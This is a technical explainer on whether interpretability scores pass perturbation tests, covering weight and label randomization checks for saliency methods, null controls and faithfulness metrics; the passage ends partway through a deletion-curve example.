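# Perturbation tests of interpretability scores: do they respond to what they claim to measure?

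## What it means to test an interpretability score by perturbation

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network learns its abilities from data through a training process that developers set up, and the developers usually understand the resulting mechanisms no better than anyone else. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists what people hope to gain from understanding those mechanisms, including ways to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous behavior and to predict how they will act in new situations.

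Researchers who propose an explanation of a network usually attach a number to it, such as an accuracy or a correlation, and offer a high value as evidence that the explanation is good. This number is an interpretability score, and the rule that produces it is a metric. A perturbation test checks the score by changing the network, the labels, the input or the explanation in a known way and seeing whether the score responds as it should.

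### Networks and the explanations that researchers score

A neural network applies a long series of arithmetic steps to a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The weights stay the same for every input once training is over. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers produce for one particular input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the training labels, which are the correct answers that come with the training examples ("cat", "flamingo"). An untrained network has the same architecture as the network under study but random weights.

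A feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for its importance to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the input features. For an image, the result is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. Scores for attributions are mostly meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well the explanation matches what the network computes, as opposed to how convincing it looks.

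A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a network's activations, and its score is its accuracy. A unit description is a short text describing what activates one small part of a network. This unit may be a single neuron, but Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count any single number computed from the input as a unit. They show that most existing scores for descriptions compare the list of the unit's activations on every input in a dataset with the concept vector, a list of whether the described concept is present in each input.

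A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units out of a large set. These units are called latents, and many have a description in words. The auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model, given only the description, predicts when the latent is active. A causal alignment matches the steps of a proposed algorithm to places inside a network. Its usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how often swapping internal states between two inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

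### Testing an explanation, a method or a metric

A perturbation test can check an explanation, the method that produced it, or the metric used to grade it, and discussions of these tests often confuse the three. Suppose a saliency map highlights a bird's beak. Covering the beak and checking whether the network still recognizes the bird tests that one explanation. Running the same saliency method on an untrained network tests the method. If the method highlights the beak again, it is at fault, and every map it has produced is suspect. Scrambling the map and grading the scrambled version for faithfulness tests the metric. If the grade does not drop, the metric is at fault, and every ranking of methods based on it is unreliable, even where the methods themselves are sound.

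In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) define meta-evaluation as "the process of evaluating the evaluation method". They explain that it is hard because explanations, unlike a network's predictions, have no correct labels to compare them with. Writing those labels would require already knowing how the network works, so researchers can't directly check whether a metric has scored an explanation correctly. In one of their examples, two metrics meant to measure faithfulness scored the same three attribution methods, and the simplest method came first under one metric and last under the other.

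### Destructive and irrelevant perturbations

Perturbation can test a score even when the correct value is unknown, because researchers can often still know how the score should change. If a score measures X, it must fall when a destructive perturbation removes X, and it must stay the same when an irrelevant perturbation changes something else and leaves X intact.

Whether a perturbation is destructive depends on what the score is meant to measure. Suppose someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses in a set of CT scans and retrains the network. This is destructive for a score meant to show how scans relate to diagnoses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this form of test to saliency methods. There is no reason to expect any particular change in a score that only measures whether a map highlights few pixels or many.

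Hedström and colleagues turned the distinction into a procedure for grading metrics. They call a perturbation minor if the network's predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes. To perturb the weights, for example, they multiply each one by a random number centered on 1, with a spread of 0.001 for the minor version and 2.0 for the disruptive one. A good metric should give similar scores and keep its ranking of explanation methods after a minor perturbation, and respond clearly to a disruptive one. They combined these requirements into a grade between 0 and 1 and applied it to ten metrics on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The average grades ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, well short of the ideal grade of 1.

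Passing such tests is necessary for a trustworthy score but not sufficient, as Oikarinen and colleagues say of their own tests. Useless explanation methods can do well on some of them. A method that draws the same picture whatever the network does will pass every test with an irrelevant perturbation, and one that draws random noise will do well on destructive tests that only check whether the picture changes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved a version of the result for noise in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The usual weight-randomization test compares saliency maps from before and after the weights are randomized, and treats low similarity as success. Two maps of independent noise have almost no similarity, so noise gets close to the best possible result.

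Failing a perturbation test is not always conclusive either, because the perturbation may have destroyed less than the researcher thought. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, an image network whose "skip connections" carry signals past each group of layers, and found that its outputs were still strongly correlated with the original ones. When a network changes this little, a faithful explanation of it should also change little, even though the test would count that as a failure.

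*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined a common way of interpreting the latents of sparse autoencoders: finding the next word that appears unusually often when a latent is active. The acceptance rule required the word to be more than four times as frequent as normal. The researchers built 16 meaningless candidates, including random directions and latents with scrambled coordinates, and the rule rejected all of them. They then removed the contributions of strongly enriched latents that the rule had accepted, one at a time, from the language model. Among the latents they could evaluate, removal harmed the model's predictions of the associated word more than its other predictions in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for control latents with similar activity. Enrichment is therefore informative, but the rule's rejection of every meaningless candidate gave little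 indication that the other 55% would fail this test.

### Shifting the input without changing the computation

The cleanest example of an irrelevant perturbation comes from Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They added a constant to every input and adjusted the network so that the constant cancelled out. A unit in the first layer computes

w·x + b,

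where x is the input, w the weights and b the bias. If every input becomes x + m, the researcher replaces the bias with b − w·m, and the unit then computes

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

Each first-layer unit has the same value as before, so the values in all later layers are unchanged. The two networks have identical weights and give identical predictions, and an explanation of one should also apply to the other.

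Kindermans and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by shifting the pixel values from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%. Maps of the plain gradient, which records how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, were identical for the two networks, but maps of the gradient multiplied by the input differed. In a made-up example, the gradient is 0.5 at both a white pixel in the digit (value 1) and a black pixel in the background (value 0). The products are 0.5 and 0, so only the digit pixel looks important. After the shift, the pixel values are 0 and −1 and the products are 0 and −0.5, so only the background pixel looks important.

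Integrated Gradients, a popular method, measures importance relative to a chosen baseline image. Its maps changed when the baseline was all zeros, but not when it was the darkest pixel value in the data, which shifts along with everything else. Perhaps the maps should differ with the all-zeros baseline, because all zeros is a black image in the original encoding and a white one after the shift, so the two maps compare the digit with different things. But a reader who sees only the finished map can't know this, which is one reason Sarpong and Commey want authors to report the baseline with every attribution.

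Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat, faint enough that the digit remained visible. They obtained maps that showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. Darkest-pixel Integrated Gradients was among the methods that failed this time.

Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, was one of the methods that passed the original shift test. But Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly change when the network's weights are randomized. Neither kind of test can replace the other, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists them as complements in its catalogue of explanation tests.

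### Chance and the null

A null is the destroyed version against which researchers compare the real result, such as a network with random weights, data with shuffled labels, or a scrambled explanation. Its score has to be measured in an experiment, whereas chance, the score that blind guessing would achieve, can be calculated (0.50 for two equally common answers). The null often scores well above chance because destroying one thing leaves others intact. An untrained language model still receives real words, for example, and a probe can learn a good deal from those. A score that beats chance shows that there is a signal somewhere in the setup, but it must also beat the null to tie that signal to what the researcher destroyed.

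*Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about false positives in research done with generative AI, gives a numerical example of the difference. Suppose a system picks the right answer out of 100 options 90% of the time. If it would succeed only 1% of the time were the researcher's claim false, then success is 90 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, which is strong evidence. Now suppose the researcher actually runs the null and it succeeds 30% of the time, as if the task had only about three options. The ratio falls from 90 to 3. *Phantom Evidence* adds that the null must go through the entire analysis, including any selection of the best results, because selection alone can raise a meaningless score.

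*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data. At least 15 showed large positive effects that disappeared under strict nulls. One family of hypotheses gave positive results in all 24 comparisons but then survived in none of six splits of the data.

The choice of null also matters. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of claims about how language models explain themselves, tested a direction in a Llama model's activations that was supposed to carry a particular cue. In one of the main tests, a null based on shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the direction's effect, far too much to meet the study's standard. The study concluded that beating a random direction with matching geometry, which is an easier null, is not enough. Some researchers who work on probes build a null into the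 score itself. Their score, selectivity, is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels.

### The dead salmon

The best-known case of running a whole analysis on something with no signal to detect comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then analyzed the scan with standard software and a threshold of p < 0.001, so a point with no real activity would pass less than one time in a thousand. Sixteen of 8,064 points passed, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

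The cause was the number of tests. At a threshold of one in a thousand, 8,064 tests should produce about eight false alarms by chance, and because neighboring points in a scan tend to vary together, false alarms clump into what looks like an active region. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. When Bennett and colleagues applied two of them, no active points remained, even at much looser thresholds. In a later journal paper, they reported that 67 of the 260 studies of the relevant type in *NeuroImage* in 2008 gave no corrected results.

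*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on similar false findings about neural networks, takes its name from the fish. The salmon result arose by chance across thousands of tests, and a known correction removed it. Some scores are high even when there is nothing to find, for reasons that no correction can fix. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example from physics, where researchers look for simplified descriptions of complicated systems and check that a description can predict its own future. A description that replaces every state of the system with zero predicts its own future perfectly, since the future is also zero. It passed the check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and the other five were numerical errors. More data would not have helped, because the check never measured whether the description retained anything about the system.

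### An example with numbers

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell from a language model's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense. Half of the sentences are, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The probe scores 0.80. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model, and that probe scores 0.76. Because the two scores are so close, the 0.80 alone doesn't show that the model learned to represent tense.

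The comparison with chance shows that a probe can read tense from the activations, but not that the model learned to represent tense. The input already contains words like "walked" and "was", and layers with random weights jumble them without erasing them, which is enough to raise the score from 0.50 to 0.76. Any evidence of learning must come from the four points above 0.76.

Whether the four-point gap is real depends on the number of test sentences and how much scores vary across untrained networks, which a paper might not report. With 1,000 test sentences, the gap is a little over two standard errors if the two accuracies are independent, which is suggestive. With 200, it is about one standard error, which is weak evidence. A score of 0.80 would be unremarkable if twenty untrained networks, each with different random weights, scored anywhere from 0.70 to 0.82, but it would stand out if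 they all scored between 0.75 and 0.77. In the second case, the researcher could say that training had made tense somewhat easier to read from the activations. Showing that the model uses tense for anything would require changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output.

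## Saliency maps after the weights or labels are randomized

A saliency method is flawed if it produces the same map for a trained network and an untrained one. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this reasoning. One randomizes the weights of a trained network, and the other trains a new network on shuffled labels. A method does well on either test if the new saliency map differs from the original.

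### Randomizing the weights

The main version of the weight test is cascading randomization. The researcher computes a map for one image and one class with the trained network, then gives the output layer new random weights and computes the map again for the same image and class. The researcher repeats this for each layer below, keeping the layers above it random, until the layer that receives the pixels is also random and the whole network is untrained. Another version randomizes a single layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, which shows how much the map depends on each layer.

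A good saliency map should change when the network's weights are randomized. For example, if a network with two inputs outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on several networks. The largest was Inception v3, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 blocks. The others were a small convolutional network and a network of fully connected layers, each trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. On MNIST, the convolutional network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly and the fully connected network 98.7%, so both had learned a lot that randomizing their weights could erase. The findings were the same whether the new weights came from a bell-shaped or a uniform distribution.

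The table lists the main methods and what happened to their maps under cascading randomization.

| Method | How it makes a map | After the weights became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Records how much the output for the class would change if a pixel changed slightly | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Outlines stayed, signs became scrambled |
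| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a baseline image and the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Outlines stayed, signs became scrambled |
| Guided Backpropagation | Passes only positive values back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map | Almost no change |

The two methods at the bottom failed on every network and dataset, even when no trained weights remained. Adebayo and colleagues also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor checking the maps for signs that the network used the right bones would have found those signs in both.

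### Measuring how similar two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by importance and correlates the two rankings. The signed version distinguishes pixels that count for the class from pixels that count against it, while the absolute version uses only the size of each value. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), slides a small window over both maps and compares the average, spread and pattern of the pixel values inside it. The fourth divides each map into cells, summarizes the directions of the edges in each cell with a histogram of gradients, and correlates the histograms of the two maps.

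To find out what unrelated maps would score, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. Noise is an easy baseline to beat, however, since it doesn't account for how similar two maps of the same photograph would be merely because both contain its outlines.

The measures sometimes disagreed, so the verdict on a method can depend on the measure. For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the other three measures stayed well above zero. In the maps for the example photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. Someone who only looked at the maps would have thought the explanation was intact. Adebayo and colleagues say that Grad-CAM passes,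 but its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed high, close to that of the two methods that failed.

### Training on shuffled labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8. They trained networks on the shuffled data until the networks reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. No general rule connects the pictures with these labels, so the networks had to memorize them, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

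Gradient maps changed substantially, as did those of SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM maps broke into more disconnected patches. Guided Backpropagation maps changed this time, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class, so they would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been randomized. The signs in the Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps changed, but the shape of the digit was still visible.

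Randomizing the labels destroys less than randomizing the weights. A network that memorizes random labels still has to tell one digit from another, and on MNIST only the strokes can distinguish them because the background is blank. Some overlap with the original saliency map may therefore be correct. Researchers can vary how much they destroy, and DFKI's catalogue includes a version that shuffles only some of the labels.

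### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several saliency maps and found that those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar.

They used a tiny network to show how edges can get into a saliency map. The network applies one 3 × 3 filter across the image, sets negative results to zero (ReLU) and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighboring positions where the result was positive. In an even patch of sky, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so the gradient is the same across the patch. At the border of an object, some results are positive and others are set to zero, so the gradient changes. The border therefore shows up in the map even though the filter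 is untrained.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a stronger result for Guided Backpropagation. Their network has one layer of N random filters followed by random output weights. Its output for class k is

f_k(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ · ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ),

where yⱼ is the j-th small patch of the image x, wᵢ is the i-th filter, and Vᵢⱼ is the output weight that connects the two to class k. The gradient for patch j is the sum of Vᵢⱼwᵢ over the filters that respond to the patch, meaning those with wᵢ · yⱼ > 0.

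A filter that responds to a patch slightly resembles it, since the two have a positive dot product. Averaging many such filters cancels their random differences and leaves a copy of the patch. This copy never appears in the plain gradient, because about half the output weights are negative, and the positive and negative contributions cancel into noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative contributions, so the remaining filters add up to a copy of the patch. When the patches are put back together, the map is approximately the image itself, and it is the same for every class. For 3 × 3 filters on color images, a thousand or so filters bring the error below 0.1, and ordinary networks can have that many.

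The proof assumes random weights, but Nie and colleagues saw the same behavior in a trained network. They gave a photograph of a tabby cat to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and computed maps for the cat class and for randomly chosen other classes. The gradient maps differed greatly from class to class, while the Guided Backpropagation maps were almost identical.

A related weakness affects other methods that replace the gradient with their own rules. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions. One common version of LRP counts only positive contributions. Going back through a layer then means multiplying by a matrix without negative entries, and the whole map comes from a long product of such matrices. Under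 mild conditions this product approaches a matrix of the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Whatever vector v arrives from the top of the network, the result is

cγᵀv = (γ · v)c,

which is always c multiplied by some number. The last layers, where the network decides between a cat and a dog, can make the map brighter or fainter but can't change its pattern. In VGG-16, this kind of LRP produced nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel" on a photograph of both. Other researchers had used it to look for evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

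Sixt and colleagues tested eight families of modified rules. Only DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input, still depended on the later layers. Its rule lets positive and negative contributions mix during the backward pass. When the researchers removed the mixing, DeepLIFT also stopped depending on the later layers, as their theory predicts.

### Multiplying by the input, in images and in text

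Integrated Gradients keeps the outlines of the image for a simpler reason. Its last step multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so on MNIST with a black baseline, the background stays blank whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by multiplying images by random numbers in place of gradients, and found that the structure of the image still dominated the result, especially when most of the pixels were zero.

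Whether Integrated Gradients fails the randomization test depends on whether the signs of its values are kept. Adebayo and colleagues first reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations in a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) that Integrated Gradients passes when the signs are kept. The signed values also add up to approximately the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline, a property that is lost when absolute values are taken. Adebayo and colleagues then included signed comparisons in the full paper. A map that shows all important pixels in one color, whatever their sign, hides the part of Integrated Gradients that depends on training.

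Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplication by leaving it out. On an Inception network, the Integrated Gradients map without the multiplication looked random once the top three layers were randomized, and its SSIM with the original map was about half that of the full version.

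Kokhlikyan and colleagues then repeated the test on text, with a BERT language model trained to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. Both versions now changed as soon as the top layer was randomized, and the median similarity to the original explanation was close to zero. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and they added up the importance values of those numbers to get one value per word. Positive and negative values largely cancel in this sum. Unlike photographs, the lists also have no outlines that could show through in the explanation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency methods are more sensitive to randomization on text than on images.

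Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found a less favorable result on text. They used four language models and four datasets, and randomized only the layers that turn the model's representation into a classification. For comparison, they also trained a second network that differed from the first only in the random starting weights of those layers and made nearly the same predictions. For each pair of networks, they took the most important quarter of the words in each explanation and divided the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 14%.

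| Method | Overlap between two trained networks | Overlap between a trained and a randomized network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

With the plain gradient, randomizing the classification layers changed the explanation no more than retraining them did. Only SHAP, which estimates a word's importance by removing words and measuring how the output changes, clearly distinguished the two situations, so applying a method to text doesn't guarantee that it passes. The conflict with Kokhlikyan and colleagues probably comes from how each group reduced the list of values for a word to a single number. Zafar and colleagues treated the list as a vector and used its length, which is never negative, so their explanations lost their signs, as the one-color maps of images did.

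### Whether the pictures are to blame

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that Guided Backpropagation might have failed because of the images in the test. The digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so a correct map of a trained network highlights it. An untrained network also passes on information about the digit, so a correct map of that network may highlight it too. The two maps then look alike, and the method fails the test even though both maps are correct. ImageNet photographs usually have one object in the middle, so they could cause the same problem.

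Yona and Greenfeld therefore proposed measuring the effect of training across several tasks. For an image x, they define this effect as

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x),

where S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network, and the last factor is the probability that an image like x belongs to task t. The original test is the special case that includes only ordinary tasks. They present the formula as a correction for confounding, on the grounds that the task influences both the trained network and the choice of image. This framing is weaker than the example behind it, because comparing two maps of the same image already holds the image fixed. Their stronger point is that a method can depend on the weights without showing it on every task.

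They built tasks in which a trained network should use a different part of the image from an untrained one:

- They deleted the lower half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to say which images were incomplete. On intact digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of an untrained network.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both were 99% accurate, and each network's maps highlighted the object that it had to name.
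- They placed two small ImageNet pictures next to each other, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a fixed group of five classes. It was right about 77% of the time. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while maps of an untrained network, and of one trained only on ordinary ImageNet, highlighted both pictures.

Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed in all three cases. These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation's maps never depend on the weights, but they don't show that the maps are reliable on ordinary photographs, where most people would use them. The maps for bone X-rays also looked the same with and without training. The evidence is mainly example maps for readers to judge by eye, a practice the original paper warned against. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that so many methods pass on a well-chosen task that the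 test no longer helps anyone choose between them.

### Why noise gets a good result

Binder and colleagues found that the weight test disagreed with deletion tests of saliency maps, which measure how far the network's output falls when the most highlighted regions are covered. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, replacing the 30 most highlighted regions of each photograph with a blurred copy. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients by a wide margin on this test, although they do worse on the weight test. Deletion scores have their own problems, but a disagreement this large needs an explanation.

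Part of the explanation is that noise does well on the weight test, and the formula for SSIM shows why. For a window in two maps A and B, the formula is

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)].

The μ terms are the average values in the window, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The covariance measures whether the two maps rise and fall together. For two maps of independent noise it is zero, and the second factor shrinks to

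C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

which is close to zero because C₂ is small. The first factor is never larger than 1, so SSIM as a whole is close to zero. Unless the covariance is negative, no pair of maps with the same averages and variances can score lower.

Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. Binder and colleagues proved the same result for rank correlation and for the average squared difference between maps. They rescaled every map to the same overall strength, which gives two unrelated maps with an average of zero an expected squared difference of 2. In their experiments, the gradient and Integrated Gradients scored close to 2, about the same as pure noise.

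Gradients of deep networks are very noisy and can vary sharply between neighboring pixels in ways that have little to do with the prediction. When the similarity between two gradient maps drops to zero, part of the drop comes from the new weights and part from this noise, and the test can't separate the two. It is therefore misleading to say that the gradient beat LRP, since its better result may be due to its greater noise.

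### What survives when the top layers are random

The other part of the explanation is that cascading randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. Binder and colleagues write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random layers above them. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, g receives no information about it, and the output can't depend on it. A faithful map therefore has to leave that pixel blank both before and after randomization.

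They showed this with VGG-16 by keeping the first 12 layers and randomizing the rest five times. In LRP maps of a photograph of a golf ball, the ball and the flagstick stood out each time and the grass stayed blank. A map of the activations at layer 12 had a similar pattern, which suggests that the lower layers had already filtered out the grass.

Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose that a unit in the first random layer receives two groups of activations, and that every activation in the strong group is at least K times as large as any in the weak group. The unit multiplies each activation by a random weight and adds up the results. When the strong group's total is positive, the probability that the weak group's total is at least as large is no more than

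½ − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), with γ = √(number of weak activations / number of strong activations).

If the groups are the same size and K is 10, this probability is about 3%. It rises to about 9% when there are nine times as many weak activations as strong ones, and would be 25% if all the activations were equally large. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them small there too. The random layers therefore scramble the network's output, but the parts of the image with the strongest activations usually still contribute most to it, so a faithful map would still highlight them.

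Skip connections have a similar effect. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, which barely changed its outputs, and split each LRP map into the part that came through the skip connection and the part that came through the random weights. The part from the random weights changed a great deal, but the complete map hardly changed because the part from the skip connection was much stronger and stayed practically the same.

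The argument about activations explains only why a good map should keep some similarity while the lower layers are intact. Once every layer is random, no trained activations are left to preserve, yet Adebayo and colleagues still found no change in Guided Backpropagation. The proof by Nie and colleagues does account for that result. Randomization also can't explain why a method gives the same map for a cat and a dog in an unaltered trained network.

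Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test, but they recommend using it only to check whether randomization changes a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Two repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to make the test more reliable. They first reversed the order of randomization, starting with the layer that receives the pixels. In either order, randomizing a single layer reduced a network's ImageNet accuracy to about 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. But every method's maps, including those of Guided Backpropagation, changed more when the lower layers were randomized first, and the differences between the methods shrank. Both orders end with a fully random network, so the difference in the maps must come from the intermediate stages, where the original order leaves the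 trained lower layers in place.

Their smoothed test deals with noise. It adds a little random noise to the image N times, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps, both for the original network and for the randomized one. The result is the similarity of the two averages:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ , (1/N) Σᵢ êᵢ ),

where eᵢ is the original network's map for the i-th noisy copy, êᵢ is the randomized network's map for the same copy, and ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. Averaging removes much of the noise in the maps and leaves whatever they have in common. Hedström and colleagues found that 50 copies were enough for a stable result.

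Similarity rose for the gradient methods under the smoothed test, as it should if noise had been helping them. It hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation and LRP. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The effect is in the direction that Binder and colleagues predicted, but most of the gap remained. Smoothing may also favor or penalize a method unfairly, since people who use a noisy method see the noisy map, not an average of fifty.

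Their efficient test does without similarity altogether. It measures how complex a map is before and after the whole network becomes random, and reports the relative increase:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e).

A map's complexity ξ is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the map's values that fall in bin i of 100. Entropy is low when most values fall into a few bins, as in a map with a small bright object on a blank background, and high when they spread evenly. The score is the relative increase in entropy after randomization, so a rise from 2.0 to 3.0 gives 0.5. The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map of it should be less orderly. A method that always draws noise scores zero, because its maps are as complex before randomization as after.

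This test's bins record how many pixels have each value but not where those pixels are. If a map's highlights moved from the cat to the sofa and the number of pixels in each bin stayed the same, the result would be zero, the same as for an unchanged map.

The efficient test changed the ranking of ten methods. Guided Backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method was best on every network and dataset. Random maps usually ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad fell slightly below them.

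Hedström and colleagues also graded all three versions with their procedure from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, in which a perfect metric gets 1, across 16 combinations of four networks and four groups of saliency methods. One or the other of the two new versions had the highest grade in every combination, but often by very little. The efficient test was clearly better on the small images of digits and clothes, where it averaged 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the original and 0.61 for the smoothed test. On the photographs in ImageNet, the changes made little difference, with averages of 0.62 for the original, 0.63 for the smoothed test and 0.62 for the efficient one.

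### The remaining disagreement

Few of these researchers would still rank saliency methods by how much their maps change. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from all ten methods they tested changed to some degree, so all ten passed the yes-or-no version of the test. Some later evaluations use the test as one check among several. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, made it one of six scores for explanations of time series, citing Yona and Greenfeld's objection. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the test to networks that locate objects in a picture and reported that explanations of one network, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

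Researchers still disagree about Guided Backpropagation. It reproduces the input image even when the network is random, and it gives almost the same map for every class. Yet it highlighted the espresso next to the baboon and did well when researchers covered the regions it highlighted. These findings are compatible if its maps depend on which features the lower layers detect but hardly at all on how the upper layers use them. Training on the paired pictures may have weakened the lower layers' response to baboons, in which case a map of those layers would show only the espresso. Covering the features that the lower layers respond to most would also damage almost any prediction. On this reading, a Guided Backpropagation map can show which features a network detects in an image, but it is poor evidence of why the network chose one class over another. Comparing the same trained network's maps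 for different classes tests this without any randomization.

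## Scores that rank feature attributions

A saliency map can do well in the randomization tests because it depends on the network's weights, but still highlight the wrong pixels. To choose between saliency methods, researchers therefore score the maps for faithfulness and rank the methods by their average scores. The ranking is unreliable if the metric doesn't measure faithfulness well.

### Deletion and insertion curves

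Many faithfulness metrics remove the pixels that a map marks as important and measure how much the network's output falls. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined two faithfulness metrics, deletion and insertion, as an alternative to checking whether a map highlights the object a person has outlined. A network might recognize cars partly by the road beneath them, and a map that correctly highlighted the road would do badly on that check.

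Suppose a photograph has four patches, showing a beak, a wing, a branch and the sky, and the network gives the class "bird" a probability of 0.90. Map A ranks the patches from most to least important in that order, and map B ranks them in reverse. To draw a deletion curve for a map, the researcher covers the patches one at a time, starting with the one the map ranks highest, and records the probability of "bird" after each step.

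| Patches covered | Probability, map A's order | Probability, map B's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
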